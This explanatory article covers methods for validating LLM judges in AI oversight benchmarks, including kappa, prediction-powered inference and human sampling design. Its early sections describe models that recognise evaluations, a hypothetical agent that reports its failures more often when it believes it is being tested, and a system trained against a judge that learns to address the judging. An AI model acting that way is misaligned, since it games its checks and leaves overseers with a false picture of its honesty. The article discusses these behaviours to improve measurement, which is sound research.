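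A benchmark can suffer from over-optimisation even if nobody trains on it directly. Developers choose among many versions of a system, and if they keep the one with the best benchmark score, they select for behaviour the stand-in wrongly rewards as well as for good behaviour. The effect is weaker than in training, but it grows with the number of versions they try. Keeping some episodes private prevents a system from memorising them, but the system can still exploit a judge's general habits, which are the same on private and public episodes.

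### When a system notices the test

A system might also behave well only when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked language models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better. This shows that models can recognise many tests when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or change their behaviour as a result.

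An agent could distort a benchmark's results even if it can't always tell tests from real work. Suppose it reports 95% of its failures when it takes an episode for a test, but only 60% otherwise. If it recognises 90% of episodes with a simulated overseer as tests and mistakes 20% of real work for a test, it will report about 92% of its failures on the benchmark but only 67% to real overseers.

Simulated overseers may make it easier for a system to recognise that it is being tested. For example, it could learn to associate the excessive politeness of simulated customers with tests. But behaving differently with simulated people doesn't prove that a system has recognised a test. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini used manipulative cues more heavily with the simulated participants, but it may just have been responding to how they talked.

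Training against a judge can produce similar signs without any awareness of being tested, because it reinforces any wording that earns approval. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the system began to add comments about the judging to its maths solutions, and by 60% of the way through training nearly all of its solutions contained them. Whether or not the system understood that it was being tested, the consequence for a benchmark is much the same, because the system has adapted to a feature of the test that real work doesn't have.

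Designers can reduce the clues that an agent is being tested by having the simulated overseer only read a log after the agent has finished. The overseer's writing style then can't reveal the test, although an artificial task or an unusually tidy set of files still might. When the overseer has to take part in a conversation, designers can give the same agent matched tasks with simulated and real overseers and compare how often it reports its failures. A difference would show that the simulation's results don't apply to real overseers, whether or not the agent had noticed the test.

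## How can a small human sample check a cheaper overseer?

Designers who can't afford human ratings for every episode can usually afford a few hundred. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026), researchers typically use such a sample to show that a judge agrees with people, then discard the human ratings and rely on the judge alone. It is better to keep the ratings and use them to correct the judge's results. The correction needs no extra human ratings, and it can help even when the judge agrees with people only moderately.

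### What an agreement rate leaves out

Suppose a language-model judge reviews 10,000 agent reports and flags some as misleading. People then assess 400 of the 10,000 reports, chosen at random, without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| | Judge flags | Judge doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flag | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| People don't flag | 8 | 328 | 336 |
| Total | 40 | 360 | 400 |

The judge and the people agree on 360 of the 400 reports, or 90%, but the judge misses half of the reports that people flag. A judge that never flagged anything would still agree with people on 336 reports, or 84%. That figure would rise to 99% if only one report in 100 were misleading.

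Cohen's kappa, written κ, adjusts for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

People flag 16% of the reports and the judge flags 10%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would flag 0.16 × 0.10 = 1.6% of reports and neither would flag 0.84 × 0.90 = 75.6%, so chance agreement is 77.2%. Observed agreement is 90%, so κ is (0.900 − 0.772) / (1 − 0.772), or 0.56. Perfect agreement would give 1, and a judge that never flags anything would get 0.

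Raw agreement is often much higher than κ. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a popular chatbot benchmark, and found that raw agreement exceeded κ by at least 33.8 percentage points for every judge. The judge with the highest κ, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% agreement but a κ of only 0.51. The choice of statistic can also decide whether a judge passes. For *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of AI-written reports on humanitarian emergencies, the researchers planned to require agreement of at least 0.7 but didn't specify which measure. All four of their judges passed on raw agreement, but only one passed on κ.

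κ also depends on the mix of cases in the sample. Suppose people had instead assessed 200 reports that the judge flagged and 200 that it didn't, and the judge had been right about each group as often as before. Raw agreement would fall to 86%, but κ would rise to 0.71, although the judge is the same. Designers should therefore publish the whole table as well as κ. It shows how many misleading reports the judge misses and how many honest ones it flags, which may matter very differently to an overseer.

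A single agreement figure can also hide differences between questions. Kim cites a study of 21 aspects of empathic communication in which κ between experts and a language model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86.

### Comparing the judge with a second person

Whether a given κ is good depends on how well people agree with each other. If two careful people reach only 0.6, a judge that reaches 0.6 with a person agrees with that person about as well as another person would.

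*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for three judges. Its benchmark asks language models to find formulas that describe scientific data. The first judge decides whether a formula that a model wrote from memory matches the published one. The second checks formulas against a list of scientific requirements, such as never predicting a negative quantity. The third compares a model's formula with the hidden formula used to generate simulated data, and gives it one of five grades.

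Five researchers with scientific training independently relabelled 135 items for each judge, without knowing the judge's verdict or which model had written the formula. Each sample contained 15 items from each of nine models, spread across the judge's possible verdicts so that common verdicts wouldn't dominate. The researchers' majority view served as the human label.

| What the judge decides | Exact agreement with the experts' label | Judge's κ with that label | Average κ between two experts (range) |
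|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the published formula | 89% | 0.77 | 0.76 (0.62 to 0.88) |
| Scientific requirements met | 92% | 0.82 | 0.87 (0.82 to 0.91) |
| Recovery of the hidden formula | 67% | 0.84 | 0.84 (0.74 to 0.90) |

The judge with the lowest raw agreement has the highest κ. Its κ is weighted, so large disagreements lower it more than small ones, whereas raw agreement counts all disagreements equally. Of this judge's grades, 98.5% were within one step of the experts' label.

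The comparison slightly favours the judges, because the majority view of five people is usually steadier than any one person's. Comparing the judge with each expert separately is fairer, and gave κ values from 0.66 to 0.88, still similar to the agreement between experts. But as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, the sample was balanced by design, so these figures don't show how often the judges agree with people across the whole benchmark.

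The choice of human label can matter even more. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

### Correcting the judge's average

Agreement statistics describe a judge's errors without removing them. A method called prediction-powered inference uses the same human labels to remove the errors from the average. It starts from an identity that holds for any set of episodes:

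average human verdict = average judge verdict + average of (human verdict − judge verdict)

The designers know the judge's average over all 10,000 reports. They would need 10,000 human labels to know the average difference exactly, but a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of it. In the example, the judge flags 12% of all the reports. On the 400 that people also assessed, people flag 16% and the judge flags 10%. The corrected estimate is

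12% + (16% − 10%) = 18%

This is higher than the 16% from the human labels alone because the judge flagged, by chance, a smaller share of the sample (10%) than of the full set (12%). The sample therefore probably contains slightly too few misleading reports.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a formula for the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error:

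standard error = √(variance of the differences / human sample size + variance of the judge's verdicts / full sample size)

Each difference is +1 if only people flag the report (8% of the sample), −1 if only the judge does (2%), and 0 if they agree (90%). The variance of the differences is therefore 0.08 + 0.02 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056. The table compares the corrected estimate with the alternatives.

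| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 reports | 12% | 0.3 points | 11.4% to 12.6% |
| People alone, 400 reports | 16% | 1.8 points | 12.4% to 19.6% |
| Judge corrected with the human labels | 18% | 1.6 points | 14.9% to 21.1% |

The interval from the judge's verdicts alone is the narrowest, but it accounts only for sampling error, not for the judge's mistakes. The corrected estimate is slightly more precise than the one from human labels alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 534 human labels, about a third more than the corrected estimate uses.

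A very poor judge would make the estimate worse. If the judge flagged 10% of reports at random, subtracting its verdicts would only add noise, and the standard error would rise to about 2.4 points. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the judge a weight, w:

estimate = human average in the sample + w × (judge's average overall − judge's average in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best weight depends on how closely those verdicts follow people's, and researchers can estimate it from the labelled sample. Here it is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 17.4% with a standard error of 1.5 points. That is about as precise as an estimate from 590 human labels without the judge, though it uses only 400.

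If the judge's verdicts are given the best weight and far outnumber the human labels, the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the verdicts and the labels. A correlation of 0.3 saves 9% of the human labels, 0.5 saves 25% and 0.8 saves 64%. In the example, the correlation is 0.58, which saves about a third.

Benchmarks that rank systems need a slightly different calculation. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies the correction to the difference between two systems' scores on the same inputs, using machine translation data. The amount of human annotation saved then depends on how well differences in the automatic score match differences in the human score. If a judge adds the same amount to every system's score, the error cancels out. A judge that can tell easy tasks from hard ones but not good reports from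 bad ones will save little annotation, even if its scores correlate well with people's overall.

### Which episodes should people assess?

Kim treats the whole evaluation as a two-stage study. In the first stage, the judge rates every episode. In the second, people rate a subset, chosen with probabilities that the designers set. Planning starts with two numbers: M, the human labels that the study would need without a judge, and R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge predicts. If the judge rates N episodes, Kim's formula can be rearranged to give

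human labels needed = N / (1 + (N/M − 1) / (1 − R²))

If a study would otherwise need M = 200 human labels and R² is 0.70, having the judge rate 400 episodes reduces the requirement to about 92. Rating 2,000 episodes reduces it to 65. More judge ratings hardly help after that, because the requirement never falls below M × (1 − R²), which here is 60. If R² is only 0.1, even an unlimited number of judge ratings saves only a tenth of the human labels.

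R² has to come from a small pilot study, which may overestimate it. If it does, the main study will have too few human labels to reach its planned precision. Kim recommends assuming a conservatively low value or checking several plausible ones.

Human labels are more useful where the judge predicts people poorly, because a handful of labels is enough to measure its error where it predicts them well. Suppose a benchmark has 500 short summaries, for which R² is 0.8, and 500 long logs, for which it is 0.3. In Kim's calculations, the design that matches the precision of 200 human labels with the fewest labels has people assess 33 summaries and 61 logs, a total of 94. Sampling both at the same rate would take about 101 labels, and a design with 150 summaries and 45 logs would take 195.

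The saving over equal sampling is therefore usually modest. Kim finds at most 12.9% when R² differs greatly between the groups (0.8 and 0.1), and barely 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3. The larger benefit comes from avoiding a design that puts most of the labels where the judge already does well.

In the cheapest design, each log has about a one-in-eight chance of human review and each summary about one in fifteen. Each reviewed log's correction must therefore count about eight times and each reviewed summary's about fifteen times, or the logs will have too much influence. Kim uses a "doubly robust" estimator, which is valid if either the predictions of human ratings or the sampling probabilities are right. The designers know the probabilities because they set them, so the estimator is valid even when the judge is poor.

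Every episode must have some chance of human review, because checking only the reports that the judge flags can't reveal what it misses. In the running example, people confirm 80% of the flagged reports, which would suggest that 9.6% of all reports are misleading. But that estimate leaves out nearly half of the misleading reports, which the judge didn't flag.

### Correcting a scripted observer

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues make no assumption about where the predictions come from, so a scripted Bayesian observer can take the judge's place. Suppose a script reads the logs of 10,000 episodes and its beliefs have an average logarithmic loss of 1.40 bits. Researchers show a random 400 of the logs to people, one log per person, and ask for a probability. On those logs the people lose 1.05 bits on average and the script loses 1.35. The corrected estimate for people is

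1.40 + (1.05 − 1.35) = 1.10 bits

A script that updates more than people do on strong but misleading evidence would produce this kind of gap. The correction fixes the average even if the designers don't know the cause. If the standard deviation is 1.5 bits for people's losses, 1.3 for the script's and 1.2 for the differences between them, the standard error is about 0.061 bits, compared with 0.075 from the human answers alone. Using the script then improves precision about as much as collecting 50% more human labels.

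The same method works for simulated participants. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applies it to language models that answer surveys in place of people.

An observer's beliefs are harder to predict than a fact about a report, because two people can form different beliefs from the same log. If half of the variation in human scores comes from differences between people reading the same log, a substitute that sees only the log can predict at most the other half (an R² of 0.5), so it can save at most half of the human labels. Information about each reader, such as their starting beliefs, could raise that limit, but researchers would have to collect it for the whole population they want to describe.

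To measure a belief effect, researchers must also correct two averages, one for the system and one for the baseline. A rater can assess both systems' reports on the same task, and Gao and colleagues found that this paired design was generally more efficient in their translation data. But an observer who has read one log may already know the answer before reading the other, so researchers will often need different people for each log.

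Designers can also use human answers to improve the script, for instance by choosing a policy prior that matches people's beliefs, but they need separate answers for the correction. If they adjust the script until it fits the 400 logs, the differences between its answers and the human answers on those logs will be too small, and so will the correction. Developers who tune a judge's prompt on one set of labels likewise need fresh labels for the correction.

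### Limits of the correction

The method estimates what people would have said about every episode, so its usefulness depends on the question they answered. Kim's framework treats human ratings as the standard and doesn't address unreliable raters, which is a serious problem when people act as judges. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted many wrong answers from models trained to win approval, and correcting a judge towards those evaluators would have made it accept those answers too. If a benchmark records whether the agent opened every file, it should use that record instead of a human verdict. But when people act as observers, the benchmark is meant to measure their mistaken beliefs. They should then be asked "How likely is it that the agent opened every file?", and they should resemble the overseer.

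The human sample also has to represent the episodes that the substitute scored. Suppose a judge flags 4 percentage points too few of the short logs and 12 points too few of the long ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the right correction is 8 points. But if people assess only short logs because those cost less, the correction will be 4 points, however many they assess. For the same reason, a good result on a general measure such as the User-Sim Index can't replace a sample from the benchmark itself.

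The standard errors above also assume that the human labels are independent. If 20 people each assess 20 reports, one strict person affects 20 labels. With a correlation of 0.05 between one person's labels, the 400 labels would be about as precise as 205 independent ones. Very rare harms need a different design. If a harm occurs in 0.5% of episodes, a random sample of 400 has a 13% chance of containing none, and the usual formula for the interval is unreliable with so few cases.

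Researchers also have to repeat the check when the tested system changes. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, one judge's agreement with people (κ) was 0.76 on reports written by professionals but 0.47 on reports written by machines. Over-optimising a system against the judge during training can cause a similar drop.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly an old check can mislead. He examines an alternative correction that uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) and specificity (the share of other cases it correctly leaves alone):

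corrected rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the running example, sensitivity is 50% and specificity is 97.6%, so the method gives about 20%, with a standard error of roughly 3 points. Designers can measure the two rates once and reuse them for other systems without new human labels, but only if the judge makes the same errors on every system.

Fiedler tested ways to correct a judge's verdicts on two small language models answering biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased that deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge was much better at assessing Qwen's answers than Gemma's. The PPI++ method, with separate labels for each model,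 put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler advises caution about every estimate when a judge is this poor.

Collecting 400 new labels for each version of each system would cost about £7,300 if each label required a new participant, at the £18.16 per session that Recchia and colleagues paid. Designers can reduce this cost by having each person assess several episodes, as long as they account for labels that come from the same person when they calculate the standard error.

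### What to report

Readers can't tell whether a check still applies unless they know how the researchers did it. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, propose five forms, or "cards", with a total of 45 questions for anyone using a language-model judge:

- **Context** covers where people will use the results, who they are for and where the cases came from.
- **Evaluation criteria** covers what the judge is supposed to measure and what the criteria miss.
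- **Pipeline** covers the exact model, its version and the date of use, the full prompt and how the researchers calculated the score.
- **Evaluation** covers how they validated the judge, what harm a wrong result could do and when they will repeat the check.
- **Prototyping** covers the judges and prompts that they tried before choosing one.

The cards address the habit, criticised by Chehbouni and colleagues, of treating a judge as valid because an earlier study validated it for a different task. For an oversight benchmark, the question about the intended audience would require designers to say which overseers they have in mind. The prototyping card also recommends testing the judge on both random and deliberately difficult cases. Difficult cases help find weaknesses, but designers shouldn't add them to the random sample used for the correction unless they adjust for how they selected those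 cases.

Chehbouni and colleagues developed the cards around text summaries, safety training and data labelling, and warn that they may not suit every other use. They ask for good documentation but leave the choice of statistics open. In a more specific checklist, Fiedler asks researchers to state whether and how they corrected the judge's results, how many human labels they used, and whether those labels came from each system or only one. Fiedler also asks for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, with intervals, and any difference in the judge's quality between systems. If these figures are poor, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.
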